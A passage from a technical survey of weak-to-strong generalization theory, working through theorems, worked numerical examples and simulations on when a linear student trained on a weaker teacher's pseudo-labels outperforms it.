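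- **u < (p + 1 + Q − Q_T)/2.** The proof needs this limit on the number of pseudo-labels, and Wu and Sahai believe that it is essentially tight.

As n grows, the student's accuracy then goes to 100% if

u > Q_T − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2Q),

and to 50% if u is below this threshold. The teacher's accuracy goes to 50% if

p_T + 1 − 2Q_T < 0,

which is the usual condition for a linear classifier to fail when it interpolates n correct labels.

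A worse teacher has a larger Q_T, so the student needs more pseudo-labels. If Q_T rises by 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of n^0.1. Increasing the number of strong features, or the strength of the favouring among them, reduces the required number until 1 − r becomes the smaller term. After that, contamination from the student's other favoured features is the limiting factor.

Success is possible only if the threshold is below Q, since u must be less than Q. This condition requires p + 1 > Q + Q_T. The technical limit on u is then larger than Q, so it never rules out a successful case.

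### A worked case

In the example, Q is 1.4 and Q_T is 1.3. For the teacher, p_T + 1 − 2Q_T = 2.35 − 2.6 = −0.25, so its accuracy goes to 50%. For the student, 1 − r is 0.8 and p + 1 − 2Q is 0.2. The smaller value, 0.2, puts the threshold at u = 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. The other conditions require u to be below 1.4 and 1.55.

As n grows, the student's accuracy therefore approaches 50% with u = 1.02 and 100% with u = 1.25, but slowly. The next table gives approximate accuracies, calculated with the earlier equation for τ. The last column is for the strong model trained on correct labels for the m examples with u = 1.25.

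| n | Teacher | Student, u = 1.02 | Student, u = 1.25 | Strong model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 60% | 65% | 73% | 91% |
| About a million (2^20) | 54% | 65% | 87% | 98% |
| About a trillion (2^40) | 51% | 63% | 97% | 99.9% |

At n = 1,024, the student with u = 1.25 learns from 5,793 pseudo-labels, about 40% of them wrong, and recovers 0.43 of the performance gap. This share rises to 0.74 at a million examples and 0.94 at a trillion, and approaches 1 in the limit.

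The student with u = 1.02 outperforms its teacher in every row, but it counts as a failure under the theorem because its accuracy still goes to 50%, the same as guessing. The teacher's accuracy also goes to 50%, but much faster. The theorem's test for success is therefore stricter than outperforming the teacher.

### Few correct labels or many poor ones

In the worked case, the strong model would reach about 82% if trained directly on the 1,024 correct labels used to train the teacher, compared with 73% from the 5,793 pseudo-labels.

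That is not always so. If q rises from 1.2 to 1.35 for the student, its favoured features stand out less and p + 1 − 2Q becomes −0.1. The student's accuracy then tends to 50% when it trains on n correct labels. With pseudo-labels, the threshold is u = 1.4 and the upper limit is u = 1.55, so a student with u = 1.5 still reaches 100% in the limit. Many nearly random labels can therefore train the student better than a smaller number of correct ones.

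The student also could not find the favoured features from the unlabelled inputs alone. The standard method for this is principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which a sample varies most. Wu and Sahai note that this method fails whenever Q exceeds u, a condition the theorem assumes. The sample is then too small for the favoured directions to stand out from chance variation in the many other directions, so the student's information about the true direction must come from the pseudo-labels.

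Medvedev and colleagues prove that in a broad class of models, including ones with more informative student features, a student trained by a teacher only slightly better than random cannot reach a small error. This is compatible with Wu and Sahai's result because the two results are about different measures of error. Wu and Sahai's successful student still has a high squared error, and only the signs of its scores become reliable.

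### How a weak signal adds up

The proof quantifies how closely the pseudo-labels match the true labels. Let g_i be feature i divided by its standard deviation, and let the true label be the sign of g₁. The teacher's label is the sign of a weighted sum w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …, where the squared weights sum to 1. The teacher's accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(w₁)/π. In the example with n = 1,024, w₁ is about 0.32.

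Earlier proofs about interpolating classifiers assumed that the label depends on a single feature. Removing that feature from XXᵀ then leaves a matrix that is independent of the labels. This step fails for a pseudo-label because it depends on all 11,585 of the teacher's features.

Wu and Sahai solve the problem by rotating the axes. The student's favoured directions all have the same variance, so any rotation among them leaves the covariance unchanged, and the same holds for the unfavoured directions. Wu and Sahai keep the true feature as the first axis, then choose a second favoured axis that contains the rest of the teacher's favoured part and one unfavoured axis that contains all of its unfavoured part. The pseudo-label then depends on only three features.

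With these three features removed, the rest of XXᵀ is independent of the pseudo-labels and close to d times the identity matrix. The features are then added back using the Woodbury formula, which extends the Sherman–Morrison formula to several features at once. Most of the technical work is showing that the resulting correction is small.

As with correct labels, the student's coefficients for large n are then nearly proportional to sums of feature values times labels. Multiplying each sum by the feature's variance gives its contribution to the score on a new input. With n = 1,024 and u = 1.25, the sums come out as follows, using features divided by their standard deviations:

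- **The true feature.** The product of g₁ and the pseudo-label averages 0.8w₁, or about 0.25. Over 5,793 examples the sum is about 1,460. Multiplied by the variance of 64, it contributes about 94,000.
- **The teacher's error.** Almost all of the teacher's weight lies on the single unfavoured axis, where the sum is about 4,400. This is three times the sum for the true feature, but the variance is only 1, so the contribution remains 4,400.
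- **The other unfavoured features.** Each of these sums has random signs and a typical size of √5,793 ≈ 76. There are about a million of them, and their squares add up to a combined contribution of about 78,000.
- **The other favoured features.** Three random sums of about 76, each multiplied by 64, combine to about 8,400.

The pseudo-labels correlate more strongly with the teacher's error than with the true labels. But in the student's features, the signal for the true labels has 64 times as much variance as the teacher's error, so it influences the student's predictions more. Most of the contamination comes from chance correlations with the million other features, and only a small part from learning the teacher's error as a pattern.

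The same count in powers of n gives the theorem's threshold. The survival of the true feature is about w₁n^(u−Q). The contamination is about n^((u+r)/2−Q) from the favoured features and n^((u−p)/2) from the unfavoured ones. Writing w₁ as n^(−c), the survival outgrows both if

u > 2c + r and u > 2c + 2Q − p.

In both cases the ratio of survival to contamination is proportional to w₁√m, so if w₁ is half as large, the student needs four times as many pseudo-labels for the same ratio. Similarly, the weakest usable teacher in the appendix is one whose accuracy exceeds 50% by more than about 1/√m.

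### A correction to the threshold

The exact threshold depends on w₁, and the proof contains a questionable step here. Wu and Sahai obtain the teacher's direction by dividing its coefficient vector by its length. This gives c = (Q_T − 1)/2, and substituting it into the two conditions above produces their theorem.

However, a pseudo-label depends on each coefficient multiplied by the value of its feature. The weights on the g_i are therefore the coefficients multiplied by the features' standard deviations, as in the paper's definition of survival. Leaving out the standard deviations understates the importance of the true feature. For example, w₁ must approach 1 for an accurate teacher, but the formula in the proof sends it to zero when Q_T > 1.

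With the standard deviations included, w₁ for a near-random teacher is the same as its ratio of survival to contamination, which gives c = (2Q_T − p_T − 1)/2. The threshold becomes

u > 2Q_T − p_T − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2Q).

This is lower than the published threshold by p_T − Q_T, which is always positive. In the worked case it is 1.05 instead of 1.1, so u = 1.02 still fails and u = 1.25 still succeeds. The theorem's guarantee of success remains correct because it requires more pseudo-labels than necessary, but the theorem wrongly predicts failure between the two thresholds.

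Wu and Sahai infer that a strong model cannot improve by training on its own labels, because their range of successful cases is empty whenever the teacher is near random and has the same exponents as the student. With the corrected w₁, the range is not always empty. For example, if both models have p = 2, q = 1.4 and r = 0.2, and u = 1.5, then at a million examples the teacher's accuracy is about 56% and the student's about 75%.

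### Simulations with 50 correct labels

Wu and Sahai tested the predictions on artificial data with n = 50. They used five equally spaced values of u from 1 to 1.3, which give values of m from 50 to about 160 pseudo-labels. They trained eight teachers and, for each teacher, 16 students at every value of m, and measured accuracy on 100 new examples.

The teacher's exponents were p_T = 1.4, q_T = 0.9 and r_T = 0.5. In the first setting, the student had p = 2, q = 0.6 and r = 0.6, for which the theorem's threshold is u = 1. In the second, it had p = 1.5, q = 0.6 and r = 0.8, for which the threshold is u = 1.7, far above the values tested. The teachers' accuracy was close to random guessing, and the students' accuracy rose with m. Wu and Sahai report that the theory correctly predicted which student would succeed. The strong model always did better with correct labels than with pseudo-labels.

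These simulations are a limited test. In the first setting, the theorem requires u to be less than Q = 1.2, so it predicts success for only two of the five values. With 50 examples, the accuracies are also far from their limits. Since p_T equals Q_T, the published and corrected thresholds coincide, so the results cannot distinguish between them.

The paper also compares interpolation with a student that averages the training examples of a class. Averaging did significantly better at this sample size. Wu and Sahai relate this to early stopping, because the first few steps of gradient descent produce roughly the same classifier as averaging.

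The worked case, with n = 1,024 and u = 1.25, shows the same effect. The four sums listed above describe an averaging student exactly, and its accuracy would be about 78%, while the interpolating student reaches 73%. At this size XXᵀ is not yet close to a multiple of the identity, because the favoured features raise a few of its eigenvalues, and this shrinks the true coefficient further. Fitting every pseudo-label therefore does not cause the student's success in this model, though the theorem shows that a student can succeed with an exact fit.

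### Several labels per example

An example can have several labels, as when a photograph shows both a dog and a car. With k possible labels, the teacher and the student each learn k yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label. A prediction counts as correct only if all k answers are right.

The thresholds stay the same, even if k grows like a small power of n. Each classifier behaves as in the two-class theorem, and the probability that a given one deviates is small enough that the sum over all k is still small. The result requires every true direction to be among the favoured features of both models. Below the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate does not go to zero. Wu and Sahai sketch an argument that, for a fixed k, the student would then get all k answers right with probability about 2^(−k), the same as by guessing.

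The paper has no theorem for ordinary classification into k classes, where exactly one class is correct. This case is harder to analyse, partly because each class has few positive examples, about 1% of the total if there are 100 classes.

A teacher can avoid this problem by answering a yes-or-no question about every class, such as whether the score for that class is positive. Each class then gets a "yes" on about half of the examples. Wu and Sahai argue that in some cases a student would succeed with these poor but plentiful answers and fail with the same number of correct single-class labels. They connect this to the common practice of training a student on all of a teacher's scores instead of only its top choice.

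### Limits that Wu and Sahai acknowledge

Gaussian features make the proof manageable because rotating the axes leaves independent Gaussian features independent. Wu and Sahai expect that one could relax the Gaussian assumption to allow other distributions without extreme values. They chose the two-level covariance and the subset relationship as the simplest assumptions that allow a proof, and they think more complicated features would require a much longer proof.

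The jump from 50% to 100% corresponds to a performance gap recovered of 1, which experiments do not show. Wu and Sahai give two reasons. The first is that real sample sizes are finite, and the accuracy may approach its limit slowly. The second is the imperfect alignment of the true direction mentioned earlier, which would keep the student's accuracy at intermediate levels. They support the second reason with an approximate calculation that treats XXᵀ as an exact multiple of the identity.

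A linear model simplifies a neural network, but the paper mentions two situations in which it may be accurate. In the first, fine-tuning barely changes the network's weights, so the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output with respect to those weights. In the second, researchers train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activations to find out what information the activations contain. In both situations, the features would still need a suitable covariance.

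In the theorem, the student never copies its teacher, although Burns and colleagues sometimes saw students do so. One reason is that the theorem's student always has many more features (d) than pseudo-labels (m). Wu and Sahai would expect imitation if m were much larger than d, since the student would then have enough data to learn the teacher's direction fully.

They also conjecture that imitation can occur when m is smaller than d, if the student's features have three levels of variance instead of two. Suppose the teacher's errors lie mostly along a direction with low variance for the teacher but intermediate variance for the student. With enough pseudo-labels, the student would learn that direction and repeat the errors. With fewer, it could learn the true direction first and outperform its teacher. Wu and Sahai expect the range of m in which this happens to widen as the intermediate variance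 falls.

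## Which teacher errors the student repeats on new data

Wu and Sahai's student predicts well because the teacher's error lies along a direction in which the student's features vary little. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) derive a more general rule for regression. The rule splits the teacher's error into a part that the student repeats on new data and a part that it absorbs, which means the student fits that part on its training inputs with almost no effect on its other predictions.

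### The principal part of a representation

A representation is the vector of features that a pretrained model computes from an input. Xue and colleagues keep the teacher's and student's representations fixed and train a linear function on each by ridge regression. The teacher learns from n true labels, and the student learns from the teacher's real-valued predictions on m other inputs. The ceiling model learns from true labels for the same m inputs.

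The theory assumes that each representation has a principal part and a tail. In the principal directions, the sample is large enough for the features' covariance, and their correlation with the labels, to be close to the population values. Whatever a model learns there holds for new inputs too. The tail has to meet three conditions:

- On the training inputs, the matrix of dot products between tails is close to a multiple of the identity, or else negligible.
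- The tails of the teacher's training inputs are small or nearly perpendicular to the tails of the student's training inputs.
- No single tail direction has much variance in the population.

The earlier spectrum, with a few large eigenvalues and very many small, equal ones, is an example. The directions with large eigenvalues form its principal part. At the other extreme, when the effective rank r₀ of the whole representation is small compared with the sample size, the entire representation is principal and there is no tail to absorb errors.

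### The part of the error that reaches new data

The theorem uses two m × m matrices, P_w for the weak teacher and P_s for the strong student. Let G_w hold the dot products between the teacher's principal features on the student's m training inputs, divided by m, and let G_s be the same for the student's features. Then

P_w = G_w(G_w + ρ_w I)⁻¹ and P_s = G_s(G_s + ρ_s I)⁻¹, with

ρ_w = β_w + γ_w/n and ρ_s = β_s + γ_s/m.

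Here β is the explicit ridge penalty, applied to the average squared error, and γ is again the total variance of the tail, so γ_w/n and γ_s/m are the implicit penalties on the same scale. (The paper's main text uses the student's sample size in ρ_w, but its proof uses the teacher's, as it should.)

Multiplying a vector of m labels by P_w gives the predictions of a ridge regression on the teacher's principal features. P_w multiplies the labels' component along each eigenvector of G_w by g/(g + ρ_w), where g is the eigenvalue. P_s does the same with the student's features.

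Let the vector y hold the true labels of the student's training inputs, which the student never sees. Xue and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the student's and the ceiling's predictions on new data is

gap = ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²/m,

up to an error that vanishes as the samples grow. The vector (I − P_w)y is the part of the labels that the teacher fails to learn, and P_s keeps whatever the student's principal features can express of it. One might expect this overlap to measure how much the student can correct, but it measures how much the student loses by learning from the teacher.

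The proof has three steps:

1. The student's coefficients are a linear function of its labels. Subtracting the ceiling from the student therefore gives the model that the student would become if it trained on the teacher's errors alone, and the gap is the mean square of that model's predictions.
2. On the student's training inputs, the teacher's predictions are close to P_w y, so its errors are close to −(I − P_w)y. The teacher trained on other inputs, but its principal features have almost the same statistics in both samples, and the noise stored in its tail hardly affects the new inputs.
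3. A student trained on any error vector e makes predictions on new data with a mean square close to ‖P_s e‖²/m.

The third step holds even if the errors depend on the inputs, a case that earlier proofs about label noise did not cover. By the earlier formula, the shortest tail coefficients that fit a vector e have a squared length of about ‖e‖²/γ_s. The variance in any tail direction is at most λ_{k+1}, where k is the number of principal directions, so the tail's predictions on new data have a mean square of at most λ_{k+1}‖e‖²/γ_s. This bound is m/r_k times the mean square of e. The corresponding factor for independent noise was m/R_k, which is never larger than m/r_k. A systematic error can therefore require a higher effective rank than independent noise does, but if r_k is much larger than m, the tail can fit errors of any pattern with little effect on predictions for new data.

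The teacher's error on new data is close to ‖(I − P_w)y‖²/m when the labels' sample variance matches the population variance. Since multiplying by P_s never lengthens a vector, the gap between the student and the ceiling is at most the teacher's error.

### Fitting every pseudo-label and still improving

A second theorem gives conditions under which the student fits all its pseudo-labels almost exactly but has a lower error than its teacher on new data. Xue and colleagues call this benign overfitting, in a looser sense than the usual one, because the student's error does not have to go to zero. The theorem adds three assumptions:

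- **The student's tail is nearly uniform, and its explicit penalty is much smaller than the implicit one.** This makes the fit nearly exact. The remaining training error is at most about (β_s/ρ_s)² times the mean squared pseudo-label, or 0.8% if the explicit penalty is a tenth of the implicit one.
- **The ceiling's error goes to zero.** The first theorem only compares the student with the ceiling, so a small gap would be of little use if the ceiling were poor.
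- **The gap is smaller than the teacher's error by a fixed amount Δ.** The student's error is then lower than the teacher's by at least Δ in the limit.

The second assumption is strong because error here includes the noise in new labels, so the true labels must be almost entirely predictable from the student's features. Without this assumption, the general guarantee is that the square root of the student's error is at most the square root of the gap plus the square root of the ceiling's error. If the gap is 0.16 and the ceiling's error is 0.09, the student's error is at most 0.49, which does not rule out a student worse than a teacher with an error of 0.4. If the principal variances are all of similar size and much larger than the penalties, the student's error is the gap plus the ceiling's error, or 0.25. Xue and colleagues say they can extend the theorem to imperfect ceilings, but omit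 the details.

The third assumption is close to the conclusion, since the first theorem already equates the gap with the student's error when the ceiling is perfect. The new result is that the student can fit the pseudo-labels exactly and still achieve such an improvement.

However, the improvement does not come from the exact fit, because P_s depends only on the total penalty ρ_s and not on how much of it is explicit. For example, a student with an implicit penalty of 0.01 and no explicit penalty fits every pseudo-label. A student with the same principal features, an explicit penalty of 0.01 and no tail leaves many errors unfitted, but its predictions on new data are nearly identical to the first student's.

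Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) write in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* that when the tail is evenly spread, explicit regularization or early stopping becomes necessary to keep the student from overfitting noisy teacher labels. That is right if the number of tail directions is comparable to m, as in the earlier example with 200 directions and 100 training examples. With many more directions, however, the m/r_k bound shows that the exact fit does little harm.

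### An example worked by hand

Xue and colleagues illustrate the second theorem with a label y drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The teacher's only principal feature is a noisy version of the label,

q = √η y + √(1−η) ζ,

where ζ is independent standard Gaussian noise and η, between 0 and 1, sets the quality of the feature. The student's principal feature is y itself. Each model also has a very large number of pure noise features with little total variance, which form its tail.

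The teacher regresses y on q. Since q has variance 1 and covariance √η with y, the coefficient is √η for a large sample, and the teacher predicts

√η q = ηy + √(η(1−η)) ζ.

The teacher's prediction minus the true label is therefore −(1−η)y + √(η(1−η)) ζ. The first term is shrinkage, which pulls every prediction toward zero, and the second is noise unrelated to y. Their mean squares are (1−η)² and η(1−η), which add to 1 − η.

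The student regresses these predictions on y and gets a coefficient of η, because the noise is uncorrelated with y. On the training inputs, the student's tail fits the remaining noise, √(η(1−η)) ζ. This fit contributes almost nothing on a new input, so the student predicts ηy, with a mean squared error of (1−η)². With η = 0.6, the predictions are as follows.

| | Prediction | Mean squared error |
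|---|---|---|
| Teacher, all inputs | 0.6y + 0.49ζ | 0.40 |
| Student, training inputs | 0.6y + 0.49ζ | 0.40 |
| Student, new inputs | 0.6y | 0.16 |

On new data, the student repeats the teacher's shrinkage, which accounts for 0.16 of the teacher's error, but not the noise, which accounts for the other 0.24. For example, the teacher gives a training input with y = 1 and ζ = 1 a pseudo-label of 1.09, and the student reproduces it. For a new input with the same y and ζ, the teacher again predicts 1.09, but the student predicts 0.6.

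The matrices give the same answer. If y, ζ and q now stand for the vectors of values on the m training inputs, P_w is close to qqᵀ/m and P_s to yyᵀ/m. The part that the teacher misses is

(I − P_w)y ≈ (1−η)y − √(η(1−η)) ζ.

Since ζ is almost perpendicular to y in a large sample, multiplying by P_s leaves only (1−η)y, and the gap is (1−η)². The ceiling's error is close to zero, so the student's error is also about (1−η)².

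These values are limits, but the errors are already close to them at moderate sample sizes. With n = m = 1,000 and a million tail features of total variance 10 in each model, the teacher's error is about 0.40 and the student's is about 0.17.

The performance gap recovered, calculated from squared errors, equals η, so a student with a better teacher closes a larger share of a smaller gap. At η = 0.9, the teacher's error is 0.1 and the student's is 0.01, but at η = 0.1 they are 0.9 and 0.81. The student's error is always the square of the teacher's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a related model in which this is the lowest error the student can reach.

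The repeated error would be harmless if only the sign of y mattered. By the earlier formula for accuracy, the teacher with η = 0.6 gets the sign right on 78% of inputs. The student's prediction approaches 0.6y, which always has the same sign as y, so its accuracy approaches 100%.

Calculating the gap requires the true labels, which are not available in practice. Xue and colleagues therefore bound it by the label variance times the square of the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch a vector. They use this factor to predict student errors in tests on language models. In the example with η = 0.6, the bound is 0.4, no lower than the teacher's error. A second bound uses P_s(I − P_w)P_s and the ceiling's error, and gives the gap's exact value, 0.16.

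### Errors that the student repeats in full

Suppose the teacher has the same clean feature y as the student but trains with an explicit penalty of 2/3. Its coefficient shrinks to 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6, so it predicts 0.6y and has an error of 0.16. All of this error lies along the student's principal direction. The student learns the same coefficient and has the same error however many pseudo-labels it trains on, so the performance gap recovered is zero.

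The student also repeats the noise in the original example if it can express that noise through its principal features. Suppose the student has a second principal feature, ζ, with variance 1. It can then fit the pseudo-labels exactly with the coefficients 0.6 and 0.49, without using its tail. The same coefficients reproduce the teacher's labels on new inputs, so the student has the teacher's error of 0.40. The ceiling remains perfect, since training on true labels gives ζ a coefficient near zero. The extra feature therefore makes the student worse at learning from this teacher. Burns and colleagues feared this kind of copying from future models.

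Between these extremes, the student repeats a fraction v/(v + ρ_s) of the noise by the ridge formula, where v is the variance of the student's ζ feature. The table gives the student's approximate error for η = 0.6 and a tail of a million features with a total variance of 1, so that ρ_s = 1/m.

| Variance of the ζ feature | Student's error, m = 1,000 | Student's error, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
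| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In the last three rows, more pseudo-labels make the student worse because they lower the implicit penalty, and the student then learns the teacher's noise as if it were a pattern. Wu and Sahai conjectured this behaviour for classifiers whose features have three levels of variance.

A general rule follows when the ceiling is perfect and the penalties are small compared with the principal variances. The student's principal features then express the true labels almost completely, so P_s y ≈ y. The absorbed part of the error has a mean square of

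‖(I − P_s)(I − P_w)y‖²/m ≈ ‖(I − P_s)P_w y‖²/m.

The teacher predicts P_w y, so the student improves on the teacher only if the student's principal features cannot express some of those predictions. If those features can express everything that the teacher's principal features can, the student repeats the whole error. Wu and Sahai's student avoids this because it could copy its teacher only by using its own tail. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for errors due to the teacher's limited sample. The student inherits these errors in directions that both models share and reduces them elsewhere.

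Unrepresentative training data can also make the teacher's errors systematic. Liu and colleagues give the example of telling cows from camels when most cows in the data are in pastures and most camels are in deserts. They study linear regression in which both models have features for the animal and its background, and neither model has a tail of low-variance features. If atypical backgrounds make up the same share of the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data, the student outperforms the teacher once it has enough pseudo-labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited pseudo-labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows.

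## Teacher and student with the same features

In the theorems so far, the student improves on its teacher because their features differ. Zeinalpour and Najafi ask whether this difference is necessary. In their linear model, teacher and student have the same d features, and both are minimum-norm interpolators. They differ only in their training data. The teacher is trained on n noisy true labels, and the student is trained on the teacher's predictions for m new inputs.

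One can compare the student with its teacher, with the same model trained on true labels for the same m inputs, or with the best linear predictor, whose excess risk is zero. A student can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

### The student's coefficients as a projection

Let θ_T be the teacher's coefficient vector, and let the rows of Z be the student's m inputs. The pseudo-labels are then Zθ_T. If m is less than d, substituting them into the minimum-norm formula gives

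θ_S = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Zθ_T = P_Z θ_T.

The matrix P_Z projects onto the span of the student's inputs. In the earlier example with two features, projecting the teacher's coefficients (3, −1) onto the single training input gives the student's coefficients (2, 1).

If m is at least d, the inputs span the whole space and the student copies the teacher exactly. The student also copies the teacher if it trains on the teacher's own n inputs, because θ_T is a linear combination of those inputs. A student can therefore differ from its teacher only if it trains on fewer than d inputs, at least some of them new. It then loses part of the teacher's coefficient vector, and it predicts better than the teacher only if that part added more error than it removed.

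### Equal eigenvalues

When all features are Gaussian with variance 1, the effect of the projection follows in three steps:

1. Since P_Z² = P_Z, the student's excess risk is ‖P_Zθ_T − θ*‖² = θ_TᵀP_Zθ_T − 2θ*ᵀP_Zθ_T + ‖θ*‖².
2. The inputs favour no direction, so they span a random m-dimensional subspace, and the average of P_Z is (m/d)I.
3. The average risk is therefore (m/d)(‖θ_T‖² − 2θ*ᵀθ_T) + ‖θ*‖². The bracket equals ‖θ_T − θ*‖² − ‖θ*‖², which is the teacher's risk minus ‖θ*‖².

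Rearranging gives

student risk − teacher risk = (1 − m/d)(‖θ*‖² − teacher risk).

A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of ‖θ*‖². The student's average risk is thus a weighted average of the teacher's risk and this model's risk, with weights m/d and 1 − m/d. The student improves on the teacher on average only if the teacher is worse than always predicting zero.

Zeinalpour and Najafi remark that equal eigenvalues allow no gain without an explicit ridge penalty, because the projection shrinks signal and error alike. This is true for every teacher that does better than predicting zero, but not for teachers that do worse. Their general formula gives a gain when the noise variance exceeds d − n, with the true coefficients scaled so that their squares sum to d.

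Interpolating teachers can be this bad when d is close to n. With n = 100, noise of variance 1 and ‖θ*‖² = 5, a teacher with 110 features has an average excess risk of 11.6. A student trained on 55 pseudo-labels has a lower risk, 8.3, but predicting zero would give 5. With 200 features the teacher's risk is 3.5, and a student trained on 100 pseudo-labels has a higher risk, 4.3. So with equal eigenvalues, the student can improve on the teacher, but only when predicting zero would be better than using either.

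In ridge regression, by contrast, a second fit on the teacher's own inputs shrinks the coefficients again. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) studies the best mixture of the first and second fits. When the eigenvalues are equal and m = n, refitting on the teacher's inputs gives a better mixture than refitting on new ones. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) finds that mixing the teacher's predictions with those of a student trained on new inputs can improve on both.

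### Unequal eigenvalues and the threshold at α = 2

When the eigenvalues λ_i are unequal, the student's inputs lie mostly along high-variance directions, so the projection keeps more of the teacher's coefficients in those directions. On average, the student keeps a share of about L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + τ) of coefficient i, where τ is set so that the shares add up to m, the number of pseudo-labels. Each additional pseudo-label therefore makes the student keep more of both the signal and the error.

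Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the net effect for true coefficients that are random, with the same average square in every direction. Let s_i be the variance of the signal that the teacher has learned along direction i, and v_i the teacher's error there due to label noise. In the notation used here, their formula is

student risk − teacher risk ≈ Σ [F(1 − L_i)²(s_i + v_i) − 2(1 − L_i)v_i], with F = m/(m − Σ L_i²).

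The factor F appeared earlier in the test error formula for interpolators. If the teacher's labels had no noise, every v_i would be zero and the student would be worse than its teacher for every m below d. The student can do better than its teacher only by losing some of the teacher's noise.

Suppose that the eigenvalues are λ_i = i^(−α) with α greater than 1. Most of the signal's variance is then in the first few directions, while the teacher's noise error is spread over roughly the first n. Let V be the sum of the v_i, and suppose that m is large but much smaller than n and d. The outcome follows from the earlier result on tempered overfitting:

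1. The student learns roughly the first m directions, which contain nearly all of the signal and little of the teacher's noise.
2. It cannot learn the noise in the remaining directions as a pattern. For the student, this noise acts like independent label noise of variance V.
3. An interpolator with this spectrum turns label noise of variance V into an excess risk of (α − 1)V.

The student's error is therefore (α − 1)V, compared with the teacher's V, so the student beats its teacher if α is below 2. At α = 1.5, the student's noise error is half the teacher's. Zeinalpour and Najafi obtain the same limit from their formula, but they have to assume the formula still applies when m grows more slowly than d.

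If d is much larger than n, the teacher's noise error is (α − 1)σ² and the student's is (α − 1)²σ². For α = 1.5, these are 0.5σ² and 0.25σ². The same model trained on noisy true labels for the student's m inputs would also have an error of 0.5σ². The student thus has a lower error than either, but its excess risk does not go to zero, so its overfitting is not benign in the strict sense. The gain is largest at α = 1.5. When α is closer to 1, the teacher has little noise error to remove, and when α is closer to 2, the student removes less of it.

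### How many pseudo-labels help

With too few pseudo-labels, the student loses too much of the signal. For large m, this loss is about c m^(1−α), where c = ((π/α)/sin(π/α))^α. With α = 1.5 and V = 1, it falls below the noise reduction of 0.5 at roughly m = 57. As m increases further, the student picks up more of the teacher's noise, and at m = d it becomes a copy of the teacher.

Zeinalpour and Najafi work out which values of m help as d grows and n stays a fixed fraction of d. In the middle column of the table, m is also a fixed fraction of d, and in the last column m stays constant.

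| Decay of the eigenvalues | m in proportion to d | m constant, little label noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 < α < 2 | Student better for every m below d | Student better only above a critical m |
| α = 2 | Student better for every m below d | Not covered |
| 2 < α ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | Student better only above a critical m/d | Student never better |
| α > 2.41 | Student worse at small m/d; at larger m/d, partly unresolved | Student never better, proved up to α = 2.5 |

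The middle column applies to any positive amount of label noise, because the signal lost by the projection vanishes as d grows. The gain varies with m. At α = 2 and n = d/2, the limiting formula gives a reduction in the teacher's error of about 15% for m = d/10, 21% for m = d/4, 16% for m = d/2 and 8% for m = 3d/4.

The theory was tested in simulations with 400 features and 200 true labels, averaged over 1,000 runs. With α = 1.8 and noise of variance 0.5, the student became better than its teacher at about 17 pseudo-labels, where the formula predicts 15. With α = 2.2, this happened at about 38, where the formula predicts 34.

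With more noise, the student can outperform the teacher in two separate ranges of pseudo-label counts. With α = 2.2 and a noise variance of 2, the student was better with one or two pseudo-labels, worse with 3 to about 29, and better again above that. A teacher with this much noise has large errors even in the main directions, so losing most of its coefficients helps the student when there are only one or two pseudo-labels.

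The results depend on the spectrum and on where the signal lies. Zeinalpour and Najafi conjecture that other gradually decaying spectra behave similarly, but they don't expect every unequal spectrum to do so.

### Random features and two scarce resources

Zeinalpour and Najafi also study a student with more features than its teacher. The inputs have d coordinates. The first k have variance 1 and contain the whole signal, while the others have a small total variance. Each model receives only random linear combinations of the coordinates, N_T for the teacher and N_S for the student. The teacher trains on unlimited noiseless labels, so its error comes only from having too few features. The student fits the teacher's pseudo-labels by least squares and takes the shortest solution if there are several.

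If m and N_S are both greater than d, the student again copies the teacher. If either is below k, the student loses signal and does worse. Between these extremes, the scarcer of the two limits how much of the teacher's error gets through:

- If m is smaller than N_S, the student improves only when m lies in a bounded interval, which may be empty.
- If N_S is smaller than m, the student improves when N_S is large enough compared with k and m exceeds a threshold. Additional pseudo-labels above the threshold do no harm.

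In one example, d is 400, k is 20, the teacher has 16 features and the student has 320. The formulas predict a gain when the number of pseudo-labels, m, is between about 45 and 143, or above about 650. Between these ranges, the error peaks at m = 320, where the student has as many features as pseudo-labels. The student's features cannot express the teacher's predictions perfectly, and the part left over acts as noise, which produces a peak like the one in double descent. Simulations agreed closely with the theory except near this peak.

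In this model, the student does need an advantage over its teacher, since it can improve only if N_S is greater than N_T. The gain is also limited. Once m and N_S exceed k, the student learns the teacher's coefficients on the k main coordinates almost exactly, so it misses the same signal the teacher missed there. It can reduce only the error from the other coordinates, and that error shrinks like 1/d under the paper's assumptions.

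### Teachers that are better than true labels

Ildiz and colleagues compare the student mainly with the same model trained on true labels for the same m inputs. They ask which linear teacher would be best for a minimum-norm student. Their pseudo-labels are the teacher's predictions plus fresh noise with the same variance, σ², as the noise in the true labels, so a teacher cannot help simply by supplying less noisy labels.

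If the teacher's coefficients are t_i, the student's excess risk is approximately

Σ λ_i(L_i t_i − θ*_i)² + (F − 1)(σ² + Σ (1 − L_i)² λ_i t_i²).

The first sum compares the true coefficients with what the student keeps of the teacher's. The other term is the cost of noise, which includes the part of the teacher's signal that the student fails to learn. Setting the derivative with respect to t_i to zero gives the best teacher:

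t_i = L_i θ*_i / (L_i² + (F − 1)(1 − L_i)²).

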